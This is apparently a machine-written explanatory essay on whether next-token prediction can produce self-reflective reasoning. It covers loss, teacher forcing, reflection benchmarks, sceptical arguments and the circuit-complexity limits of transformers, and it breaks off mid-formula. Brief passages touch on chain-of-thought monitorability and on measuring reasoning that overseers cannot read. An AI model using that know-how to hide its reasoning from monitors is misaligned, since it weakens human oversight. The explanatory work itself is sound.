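# Can next-token prediction produce self-reflective reasoning, and what does the opacity of neural networks show about it?

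## What is next-token prediction, and what would count as self-reflective reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text, or token. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around such models. Developers first train them on very large collections of text until these probabilities become accurate, a method called next-token prediction. Some people hold that a system trained this way cannot reason recursively or examine its own reasoning. Others reply that the training determines what the network should output but not how it computes that output, so it could learn to reflect. Both sides appeal to the opacity of neural networks, meaning that developers cannot fully explain, in terms people understand, what their networks compute.

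Whether next-token prediction can produce self-reflective reasoning is a question about what a system does, and is separate from whether the system is conscious. Experiments can help answer the first question, but only once "next-token prediction" and "self-reflective reasoning" are clearly defined. Each phrase has several meanings, and an argument that is sound for one meaning can fail for another.

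### From text to a probability

A token is a word or a piece of a word. A program called the tokenizer converts text into tokens, using a fixed vocabulary that developers derive from a body of text before training (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). The pieces need not mean anything; for example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

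Current models process these numbers with a transformer, a network design from 2017. The transformer looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and another operation transforms each vector separately. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate this with the word "bat". Its vector may at first carry features of both animals and sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. After the last layer, the network computes a score $z_i$ for each entry in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

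A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it yields one prediction of the next token. Because the number of layers is fixed, every forward pass has the same number of successive steps, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, may already be an exception. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes that it is reportedly a looped transformer, a variant that sends the vectors through some of the same layers more than once.

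Training needs a measure of how good a prediction was. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual one with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token, and suppose that the network, given "I really like", assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.25. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability:

$$-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$$

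A probability of 0.9 would have given a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 a loss of 4.61, so confident mistakes produce a much higher loss. If the network had earlier assigned 0.10 to "really" and 0.40 to "like", the losses on those tokens were 2.30 and 0.92. The average over the three, about 1.54, is the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. Here it is $e^{1.54}$, or roughly 4.6, which means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

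The Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) says that OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for later models on a fixed set of internal data. Taken at face value, these losses correspond to a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent on the correct token.

The loss does not depend on how the network arrived at its 0.25, so recalling a memorised phrase and working through a long inference give the same loss if they lead to the same probability. Training also shapes the computation at each token to help predict later tokens, not only the next one. Attention carries information forward through the text, so the loss on a word late in a document also changes what the network learns to compute at much earlier words.

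### Teacher forcing and autoregression

The same network gets different inputs in training and in use. Write $x$ for the text given at the start, $r_1, r_2, \dots$ for the continuation that actually follows in the training data, and $\hat r_1, \hat r_2, \dots$ for a continuation that the network generates. In training, the algorithm looks for parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_i \log P_\theta(r_i \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

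In use, the program draws one token after another:

$$\hat r_i \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_{i-1}).$$

The first procedure is teacher forcing and the second is autoregression. They differ in the hat on the earlier tokens. Suppose that after "I really" the network gives "want" a probability of 0.5 and "like" 0.4. Under teacher forcing, the loss on "like" is 0.92 and the next input is "I really like", even though the network favoured "want". Under autoregression, the program may well draw "want", and all later tokens then have to continue "I really want".

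Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that the debate conflates two failures, which need different remedies. A network may have learned to predict accurately and still go wrong in use, because an early mistake becomes part of its input. Or it may never have learned to predict accurately, in which case no amount of checking and backtracking during use will recover a good plan.

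Under teacher forcing, the network never receives its own output as input, so it gets no direct practice in noticing and correcting its own mistakes. The training texts do include many examples of people noticing and correcting theirs, but whether the network learns to do the same from these examples is an empirical question.

Autoregression also makes chain of thought possible, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, describes a loop in which a forward pass leads to some intermediate text and the next pass takes that text as part of its input, until the model produces its answer or reaches a limit. The model can therefore use many passes to work through a problem that needs more successive steps than one pass contains. Multi-step computation inside a forward pass, with nothing written out, is called latent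 reasoning.

### Three things called next-token prediction

The phrase can refer to the form of the output. A language model emits one token at a time, and this remains true after every later stage of training. Taken by itself, the form rules out very little. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

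$$P(r_1, \dots, r_n \mid x) = \prod_i P(r_i \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

In the chocolate example, the network gives "really like chocolate" after "I" a probability of 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.01. Drawing the words one by one gives each phrase the same probability as drawing it whole from a list of all phrases, and *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes the same point about entire documents. So for any probability distribution over texts, including the texts that a careful and self-critical mathematician would write, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who set out this defence, also note that it shows only that a suitable predictor exists, not that a transformer of a given size can compute it or that training would find it.

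The phrase can also mean the pre-training objective, which is the cross-entropy loss under teacher forcing. A model trained only on this objective is a base model. Most claims about what next-token prediction can or cannot teach are, strictly, claims about base models.

People also use "next-token prediction" loosely, and inaccurately, for the whole training of a current model. Pre-training is followed by several further stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on selected pairs of instructions and good responses, usually with the same loss as before. In preference optimisation, people choose between the model's outputs, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model generates complete attempts, often with a long chain of thought, and an automatic check rewards the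 attempts that succeed. Training then depends on how the model's own text turned out, rather than on which token an author wrote next, as it does under teacher forcing.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that fine-tuning and learning from human feedback rewrite the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so they change the predictor itself rather than adding a filter on top. Lin also distinguishes the model from the product around it, which may add search, a code interpreter or a program that feeds results back in. If such a product corrects a mistake, the correction may come from the code interpreter rather than the model.

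How much post-training contributes is disputed, and pre-training loss is one way to examine this. The loss measures only the base model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Yet the models of late 2025 were far more capable than GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to models that reason at length.

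OpenAI's chief scientist interprets the same data differently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the later methods mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from training the predictor. The data do not settle whether this is right, because a small fall in loss does not necessarily mean a small gain in ability, and a chain of thought can greatly improve a model's performance without changing its pre-training loss.

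*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) accepts that large language models are next-token predictors, since that is what they are trained to do, but rejects the claim that they are nothing more. The same reductive reasoning could also be used to argue that they don't even predict tokens and only multiply numbers. A true description at one level doesn't rule out a true description at another, so whether some model also reflects on its reasoning has to be determined separately.

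### Recursion

"Recursive" has at least three senses in this debate.

The most modest form of self-reflective reasoning is iteration, which means applying a step to its own output. Every autoregressive model does this when it generates text, but the repetition may not help the model solve a problem. One can test whether it does by giving the model a rule and a starting value (halve an even number, triple an odd one and add one, start from 7) and asking for the result after $k$ applications. A model that really iterates should stay accurate as $k$ grows beyond the cases it could have memorised.

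Nesting requires more, because a nested problem contains a smaller problem that has to be solved first. To compute 2 × (3 + (10 − 4)), one must work out the inner bracket and then use the result in the outer one. The obvious test is to measure accuracy as the nesting gets deeper, and also when the problem is reworded. Tests about beliefs show why rewording matters. In a classic psychological task, someone puts an object in one place, another person moves it while the first is away, and the child being tested must say where the first person will look. The harder version asks what one character thinks that another character believes. Keller and Eisenmann cite work from 2023 in which GPT-4 passed the harder version in its original form but did not always pass when the researchers reworded it. The result is too old to show the limits of current models, but it does show that a correct answer to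 a well-known nested problem is weak evidence of a general procedure for nesting.

Self-representation differs in kind from both. A system represents itself if it has an internal state that stands for the system and affects what the system does. A five-line program that computes factorials by calling itself (4! is 4 × 3!) handles nesting but has no representation of itself. One possible test for self-representation is to have a model forecast which questions it will answer correctly, and to compare its forecasts with those of a second model that has seen the same record of the first model's past answers. If the second model forecasts equally well, general knowledge about language models would be enough to explain the result.

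It follows that a theorem about how deeply a transformer can nest computations says nothing directly about whether it can represent itself.

### Reflection and introspection

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025), a study that looked for reflection in partly trained base models, defines it as examining information, evaluating the reasoning behind it, and adjusting later behaviour accordingly. All three are required, so a model that writes "let me double-check" and then repeats its steps unchanged does not meet the definition.

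*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* uses the term situational reflection when a model examines someone else's reasoning, and self-reflection when it examines its own written reasoning. It tests situational reflection by planting an error in an otherwise sound chain of thought, giving it to the model and checking whether the model still reaches the right answer. It tests self-reflection by collecting the model's wrong answers, adding the word "Wait," and letting the model continue.

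In either case, the model may recover explicitly, by identifying the error in words, or implicitly, by going on to the right answer. Every correct answer counts as at least an implicit recovery, so a model would be credited with reflection even if it ignored the flawed reasoning and solved the problem afresh. Explicit recoveries are therefore better evidence, but a model can also imitate the words of self-correction, so one has to check that they changed the answer.

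It might seem that anything able to find an error in another's argument could find the same error in its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing an identical mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Told by a user that 1 + 1 is 3, a model objects. When the same statement stands at the start of its own reply, it may end the reply there. Tsui measured the gap as

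$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})},$$

so that a model which recovers from 80 per cent of users' errors and 28 per cent of its "own" has a gap of 0.65. Across 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning, the average was 64.5 per cent. These models pass a test of situational reflection and, on the same errors, largely fail a test of self-reflection.

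A limitation is that the models had not made these errors themselves. Tsui deliberately inserted them into the replies to guarantee that the models could recognise them. Models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of the mistakes they had really made and left uncorrected when the same mistakes came from a user. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest.

Tsui also looked inside models from two families and found a direction along which their internal activity differs depending on whose turn in the conversation a text belongs to. Pushing the activity along this direction made the models correct errors in their own replies. This is perhaps a very minimal form of self-representation. Tsui claims less, because the experiment cannot distinguish "I wrote this" from "this is in the reply".

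Introspection here means a report about one's own internal state that is accurate and caused by that state. Self-reflection does not require introspection. A model can find a mistake by rereading its written steps, and another model could find the same mistake from the same text. A report can also be accurate without being caused by the internal state. For example, a model may correctly report that it is unsure about an obscure date only because its training texts describe language models as unreliable on such dates. To test for introspection, researchers have to change the internal state directly, keep the text the same, and check whether the report changes to match. One such method is concept injection, which adds the activity pattern for a concept to a running network.

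### Cannot, has not, and only with further training

Suppose that a model fails one of these tests. People have drawn three conclusions from failures like this, and they need different evidence.

The claim that reflection cannot arise from next-token prediction covers every network that anyone could train this way, including networks nobody has built. It therefore needs an argument from the objective or the architecture, not a list of failures, and one clear success would refute it. Which successes count depends on what the claim means by next-token prediction. A fully trained reasoning model that reflects is a counterexample if the supposed obstacle is generating one token at a time. If the supposed obstacle is the pre-training objective, the counterexample must be a base model.

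"Reflection has not arisen" is a claim about particular models, tested in particular ways up to a certain date. It can be true even if next-token prediction can produce reflection. It is also easy to get wrong, because a model may have a capacity it does not use. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error, with no further training, the gap shrank by 89.3 per cent. Readers who saw only the first result would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked this capacity.

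Anyone who says that reflection arises only with further training accepts that some models reflect and is making a claim about the cause. The claim is false if base models already reflect. Even if it is true, the further training may have either created the ability or unlocked one that was already there. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, reported that reflection emerges through reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training creates it. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes reasoning training as unlocking a capability that pretrained models have. Tsui's models fit Pachocki's description somewhat better, since fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction closed 76 per cent of the gap, and that is very little data for building a skill from nothing. But those models had already been through some post-training. To tell which description is right,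 researchers would have to give the same test to a base model and to the model that its developers later made from it, and try seriously to draw the behaviour out of both.

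## Why do some hold that next-token training cannot produce reflection?

People often put the case against reflection in a single sentence. *Next token prediction is a misleading term* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, complains about hearing that language models are next-token predictors and therefore cannot do some task, aren't really thinking, or are only guessing. That "therefore" skips several steps. Spelled out, the premises are:

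1. Next-token training rewards a network only for matching text.
2. A network acquires only what its training objective requires.
3. Matching text does not require reflection.
4. The network has no internal loop, so it cannot go back over its own computation.
5. Errors compound as a generated text grows, so writing the reasoning out does not make up for the missing loop.

If premises 1 to 3 are all true, they are enough to show that a base model does not learn to reflect. Premises 4 and 5 concern the network's design and the way it generates text, and they would be obstacles even if the objective did require reflection.

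Different people have defended different premises. David Leslie, who works on the ethics of AI, argued from the training objective in 2023. Keller and Eisenmann quote his view that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence" and therefore lack basic capacities for semantics and intersubjectivity (roughly, for meaning something and for sharing an understanding with others). He starts from something like premise 1 and needs something like premise 2 to reach his conclusion.

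The best-known version of premise 3 comes from Emily Bender and her co-authors, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. As Grzankowski, Downes and Forber explain in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, this means that a model can produce text that people find meaningful without knowing anything about what it means. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took a similar position in 2023, writing that the models operate on "fossilized" human language and cannot understand it because they lack generative models of the world (quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, 2024). These claims are about understanding, but they extend naturally to reflection. If a network can match text without understanding it, it can presumably also match the words of someone checking an argument without checking anything.

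For premise 4, *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote that ChatGPT keeps no persistent state and applies the same rules afresh to every word. Whether a fixed stack of layers can carry out recursive computation is a mathematical question. The premise may be out of date for GPT-6 Astra, if that model is a looped transformer.

Premise 5 comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. According to a comment under Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that each token a model generates takes its input a little further from the human text it was trained on, so one mistake leads to others. How serious this problem is depends on how well models correct themselves in writing, which experiments can measure.

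All these statements date from 2021 to 2023 and were about much weaker models than today's, but the argument, if sound, would apply to any network trained to predict the next token.

### Does the objective reward only matching text?

Premise 1 correctly describes pre-training, and people on both sides accept it. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who in 2024 described next-token prediction by language models as an engineering fact. But he found it noteworthy that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen. So one can accept premise 1 and reject the sceptic's conclusion.

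The premise does point to a real weakness in the objective. In *Beyond Tokens* (2026), Iyer, Somani and colleagues note that the loss treats any departure from the training text as an error, even if the alternative means the same thing, and argue that this biases models towards surface form. Suppose that half of all mathematicians write "so n is even" and the other half write "hence n is even". The best possible prediction gives each first word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, however well the network follows the proof. Much of the loss comes from choices like this, which have nothing to do with reasoning. But a network that has worked out that n is even will still predict the word "even" better, so the objective rewards getting the content right as well as the wording.

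A common and correct reply is that post-training makes premise 1 false of current products. But the reply does not apply to base models, and it does not show that post-training supplied all the ability. The New Atlantis reports that the base model of GPT-4 scored 90 per cent on a school examination in microeconomics, while the version trained on human preferences scored 77 per cent. The two did about equally well across a wide range of tests.

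### From the objective to the network

Premise 2 is the weakest of the three. If the objective "requires" only what it names, the premise is false. In 2017 Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The New Atlantis reports that the network also became a state-of-the-art detector of whether a review was favourable, although he had not designed it to be one. Knowing that a reviewer is angry helps predict what the reviewer will write next.

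The premise is more plausible if we instead take the objective to require whatever lowers the loss. But reflection might lower the loss too, so this version no longer rules it out, and the argument would depend entirely on premise 3.

Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, observes that current models discuss themselves, and self-reference, better than most people do, though nobody had to build self-reference into them. Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had led many readers, including Aaronson, to expect that self-reference would be the secret of intelligence. Aaronson regards the models' ability as a by-product of training. It is good evidence that a network can acquire abilities nobody specified, but weaker evidence of reflection, because a model can talk about itself by drawing on descriptions of language models in its training texts.

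Critics of premise 2 often compare training with evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that survive and reproduce, and Keller and Eisenmann point out that this simple criterion produced much more complicated aims, such as defending a territory and forming social bonds. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Reproduction shaped the human brain, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about how to reproduce, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. A closer parallel is predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn to add partly because adding predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child is still adding. Alexander therefore distinguishes what a system was optimised for from what it does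 when it runs.

He also describes a study in which a team at Anthropic looked inside Claude to see how it predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. To predict it, the network has to keep count of the characters in the line. Claude represents the counts along a twisted curve in six dimensions and compares the current length with the expected one by rotating the curve. A single dimension would be too coarse, and giving each possible count its own dimension would take about a hundred. Nothing in the loss function specifies counting or rotation, so no one could have discovered this mechanism by examining it.

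The evolutionary comparison shows that a simple objective can produce a complex system, but it gives no reason to expect one in any particular case. Selection for survival and reproduction produced mathematicians, but it also produced bacteria, which survive and reproduce without thinking.

### "Just" a next-token predictor

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a system lacks an ability because its workings can be described in low-level terms. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it would be absurd to conclude that it cannot produce harmony. Brain activity can likewise be correctly described as neurons firing, and brains think. Such an argument is valid only with added evidence that the kind of system described cannot have the ability in question.

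In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) attribute the fallacy to ignoring post-training and to treating a system's training objective as a complete description of what it does. Only the second mistake applies to base models. They also accept that some facts about an untrained network limit what it can become, and cite proofs about which computations a transformer can perform. Premise 4 could therefore supply the evidence that the argument from the objective lacks.

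Cappelen and Dever make a similar complaint about the word "just". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. They then consider a stronger argument, in which the sceptic adds that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has admitted that models do these things, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that they don't, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

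This reply works less well for reflection than for understanding. Suppose a model writes a wrong step and later corrects it. A sceptic can accept that the correction happened and still propose that the model was only imitating the words of self-correction. This is a hypothesis about the cause rather than a circular argument, and researchers can test it by changing the wrong step and seeing whether the correction changes with it.

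Grzankowski, Downes and Forber offer two further arguments in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, but each supports a somewhat weaker conclusion than it seems to.

One argument is that a thing's function depends on what its makers designed or redesigned it to do. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but its makers redesigned it as a toy, so now it is a toy. WD-40 was designed to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that its makers ever changed the formula for that purpose, so on this view it is still a water displacer. Three philosophers think that language models are like Play-Doh, because developers retrain them to answer questions and give advice. By the same standard, a base model, which hasn't been retrained in this way, is still just a next-token predictor, even if people find other uses for it. But its official function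 doesn't settle whether it can reflect, just as WD-40's official function doesn't stop it from lubricating.

Another argument comes from biology. On the gene-centred view of evolution, which George Williams and Richard Dawkins made famous, natural selection acts only on genes. Critics answered that genes have to work together in a genome, and that selection at the two levels can conflict, because some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves even though this damages the genome. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which are copied from one generation to the next, from interactors, which deal with the environment and so determine which replicators succeed. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare tokens to replicators, and organised sentences and paragraphs to interactors. They argue that a model assembles a paragraph by predicting tokens, but that this does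 not explain how the paragraph is organised. They imagine one model trained on baseball and another on baking. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why only the first can answer questions about who pitched well in the 1970s.

A sceptic could answer that the training data explain the difference, which is true and requires no reference to higher levels. The comparison is more persuasive about what the network learns from the data. To predict well, the baseball model has to store how players, years and games are related, and an explanation of its answers has to include those relations. Similarly, if a model reflects, an explanation of its answers will have to include its checking. The argument allows for such an explanation but does not show that any model needs one.

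### A proof with a mistake in it

Premise 3 is best tested on a text in which someone reflects. Take a student who wants to prove that if $n$ is odd, then 8 divides $n^2 - 1$:

> Let $n = 2k + 1$. Then $n^2 = 4k^2 + 2k + 1$, so $n^2 - 1 = 2k(2k + 1)$. Try $k = 1$. This gives 6, but $3^2 - 1 = 8$. The middle term should be $4k$, so $n^2 - 1 = 4k(k + 1)$. One of $k$ and $k + 1$ is even, so 8 divides the product.

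In a text, a student writing a proof gets the middle term wrong when squaring $2k + 1$, discovers the error by trying a number, and repairs the proof with the correct square, $4k^2 + 4k + 1$. What does a network have to do to predict this text well?

Just after the student's mistake, the network has to predict $2k(2k + 1)$, which follows from the wrong line. A network that corrected the algebra and predicted $4k(k + 1)$ would have a higher loss. The network therefore predicts better if it tracks what the student believes as well as what is true.

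Next, the student stops to check. Suppose that people do this after 1 per cent of steps in general, but after 30 per cent of steps that have led them into trouble. (These figures and those that follow are made up for illustration.) A network that cannot detect the trouble will give the check a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.61, while one that can will give it 0.30, for a loss of 1.20. Detecting the trouble therefore lowers the loss by 3.40.

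After "The middle term should be", a network that only recognises the style of a correction might spread its probability evenly over ten plausible terms, giving a loss of 2.30. One that works out the square again might give $4k$ a probability of 0.9, reducing the loss by about another 2.20, to 0.11.

To get the lowest loss on this text, a network has to find the mistake, work out the repair and change its predictions accordingly, or do something with the same effect. Premise 3 is therefore false of texts like this one. But the mistake is the student's, so the objective rewards situational reflection here. A network that learns this skill may not apply it to its own output, as Tsui's results show.

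Texts like this are also less common than one might think. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) observes that people usually publish only the line of thought that succeeded and leave out the search that led to it. A textbook, for example, would print the correct proof without the check. Predicting the textbook is still related to checking, since the network has to favour steps that would survive a check, but it has to predict the result of a search that is missing from the text.

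The example also shows how weak the incentive can be. The reductions in loss above add up to 5.6. Over a passage of 100 tokens that is 0.056 per token, and if one passage in a thousand is like this, the average loss falls by less than 0.0001. A network could ignore such passages and still predict text extremely well. But the algebra needed to repair this proof also helps predict ordinary proofs, so the network may learn most of the skill from texts that contain no mistakes.

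### Modelling whatever produced the text

The proof illustrates the more general claim that good prediction requires a model of whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a 2023 interview that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that led to it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) treats text as the product of hidden human concepts and makes the narrower claim that next-token prediction can recover them. A network would then learn people's compressed picture of the world rather than the world itself.

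The narrower claim, that next-token training teaches a network about the people who write, may be enough for reflection. A written argument is part of someone's reasoning, whereas a description of a volcano is only indirect evidence about volcanoes. If the network learns about writers, it could learn how they check their work.

A perfect predictor must give the same probabilities as the process that produced the text, but it may compute them differently. Even if a network predicted a student's writing perfectly, that would not prove that it reasons as the student does.

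In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8633, 89, 97". The network has to predict the factors from 8633, and factoring large numbers is far harder than multiplying. Similarly, a scientist reads an experiment's result off an instrument and reports it, while the network has to predict it. A writer may also spend days on a paragraph that the network has to predict with a fixed number of steps per token.

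Yudkowsky was arguing against the idea that a network trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. His argument refutes that idea, because the loss can keep falling after the network reaches human ability. It also shows that text isn't necessarily easy to match just because people write it without effort, which removes one reason for believing premise 3.

Even if predicting text well enough would require reflection, it does not follow that a network will learn to reflect. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects that what would minimise the loss tells us very little about what a system will do, and another sees no reason to think that current architectures could ever predict so well. Yudkowsky, who wrote the post, concludes that since the task differs from being a human, it would be surprising if networks solved it by thinking as humans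 do. This is a problem for the argument that networks learn to reflect by modelling authors, because a network trained to predict self-correction might do so in a quite different way.

### The sceptic's best rejoinder

With the list of primes, a network can also reduce its loss without getting any closer to factoring. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. A network that learns this pattern can reduce its loss on the last digit of a factor from ln 10 (2.30) to ln 4 (1.39), even if it cannot factor anything.

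A careful sceptic can therefore give up premises 2 and 3 and make the weaker claim that the objective permits reflection but does not make it likely, because simpler shortcuts may fit the data almost as well. To predict the student's proof, a network could learn that people often get the middle term of a square wrong and that the correction is usually $4k$. After the words "but $3^2 - 1 = 8$", it wouldn't need to detect the mistake, because the student already has. Detecting the mistake would help predict only the tokens before that point, and a network could predict many of those from the general habits of people who write proofs.

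Trained networks do sometimes work like this. Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the board position from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to flip a piece, the predicted moves changed to suit the new position. The network seemed to have a proper model of the game. Later work suggested that it had no single consistent procedure for working out the board, and relied on many local rules that sometimes contradicted one another but together were right often enough to give good predictions.

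I think the argument from the objective can go no further than this, and it does not show that reflection is impossible. How likely a network is to learn shortcuts instead depends on its size, its data and how long it trains, and we can find out only by examining trained networks. To argue that training cannot produce reflection, the sceptic needs premise 4. If a transformer cannot carry out the computation that reflection involves, training can produce only shortcuts.

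## Can a transformer carry out recursive computation?

Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, long held that a mind depends on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself. A transformer seems to have no such loop because it is a feed-forward network, in which information moves only from lower layers to higher ones within a forward pass. Hofstadter did not regard earlier AI systems as intelligent at all, according to Quartz's *Q&A*. In a June 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he would never have expected deep thinking from "a network that only goes in one direction". After seeing GPT-4, he concluded that his surprise "just shows that I'm naive". Although he changed his mind about whether such networks can think, he rejected claims that language models are sentient in a later letter, which Marcus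 shared in his newsletter.

Hofstadter was responding to what the models could do, but he had no explanation of how a one-way network could do it. Part of the explanation is autoregression, which adds a loop outside the forward pass. One commenter on the transcript pointed out that the network must commit to a token after a fixed number of steps, but the answer can go on without limit. Aaronson calls this "just dynamical feedback" and does not count it as self-reference. That seems right, since feedback doesn't require a system to represent itself. But feedback may be enough for recursion, and we can describe what it adds fairly precisely using complexity theory (the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem needs).

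### The depth of one pass

A forward pass through a 60-layer network has 60 rounds of computation. The network can do a huge number of calculations in parallel within each round, but no round can use the results of a later one.

Attention lets the network look up internal vectors it computed for earlier tokens, so it does not start afresh with every word, contrary to what Newport's description suggests. Reusing these vectors saves work but does not add rounds of computation. At layer 10, the network can read only what layer 9 produced for the earlier tokens, which is the result of nine rounds. A result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only if the network outputs it as a token.

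*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures this limit as the length of the longest chain of successive operations between two points that people can read, such as written tokens. For Gemma 4 26B A4B, an open model from Google, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 at an input length of 256,000 tokens. This is much larger than the number of layers because each layer performs many successive operations. A related model, which drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly, has a bound of 608,016 if people cannot read the intermediate drafts and 23,571 if they can.

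The depth depends on the design. A looped transformer, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly is, performs more rounds of computation by reusing the same layers. If the number of loops is fixed, its depth is greater but still fixed. It avoids this limit only if it can loop more times for longer problems.

### What fixed depth allows

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to find out which problems a fixed number of rounds can solve. A circuit is a network of gates that takes $n$ bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

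TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means that the longest path from input to output has the same length for every $n$. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. Gates may have any number of inputs. These circuits can count, sort, and multiply long numbers, all of which can be done in a few steps by working on many parts in parallel.

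Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that a transformer without chain of thought solves only problems in TC0. These are the problems that polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small constant-depth circuit and connects these circuits. The number of layers is constant, so the combined circuit also has constant depth. The majority gates are necessary because attention takes averages, and polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute even a majority.

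The theorem assumes logarithmic precision, which means that the network stores each number using a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. Numbering a million positions takes 20 bits, so a network needs about this much precision to track its position in the text. With a constant number of bits, it could not average evenly over very long inputs and could compute only what is in the smaller class without majority gates. Unlimited precision would make it more powerful, but no real computer has that.

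Many recursive problems seem to lie just outside TC0, in a class called NC1. In NC1 circuits, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most theorists believe that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0.

### A nested formula, with and without working

Evaluating logical formulas is one of the hardest problems in NC1. Write 1 for true, 0 for false, ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", and take the formula in the first line below. A model that writes out its work can carry out one operation per line:

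$$
\begin{aligned}
&((1 \wedge 0) \vee \neg 0) \wedge \neg(1 \wedge (0 \vee 1)) \\
&(0 \vee \neg 0) \wedge \neg(1 \wedge (0 \vee 1)) \\
&(0 \vee 1) \wedge \neg(1 \wedge (0 \vee 1)) \\
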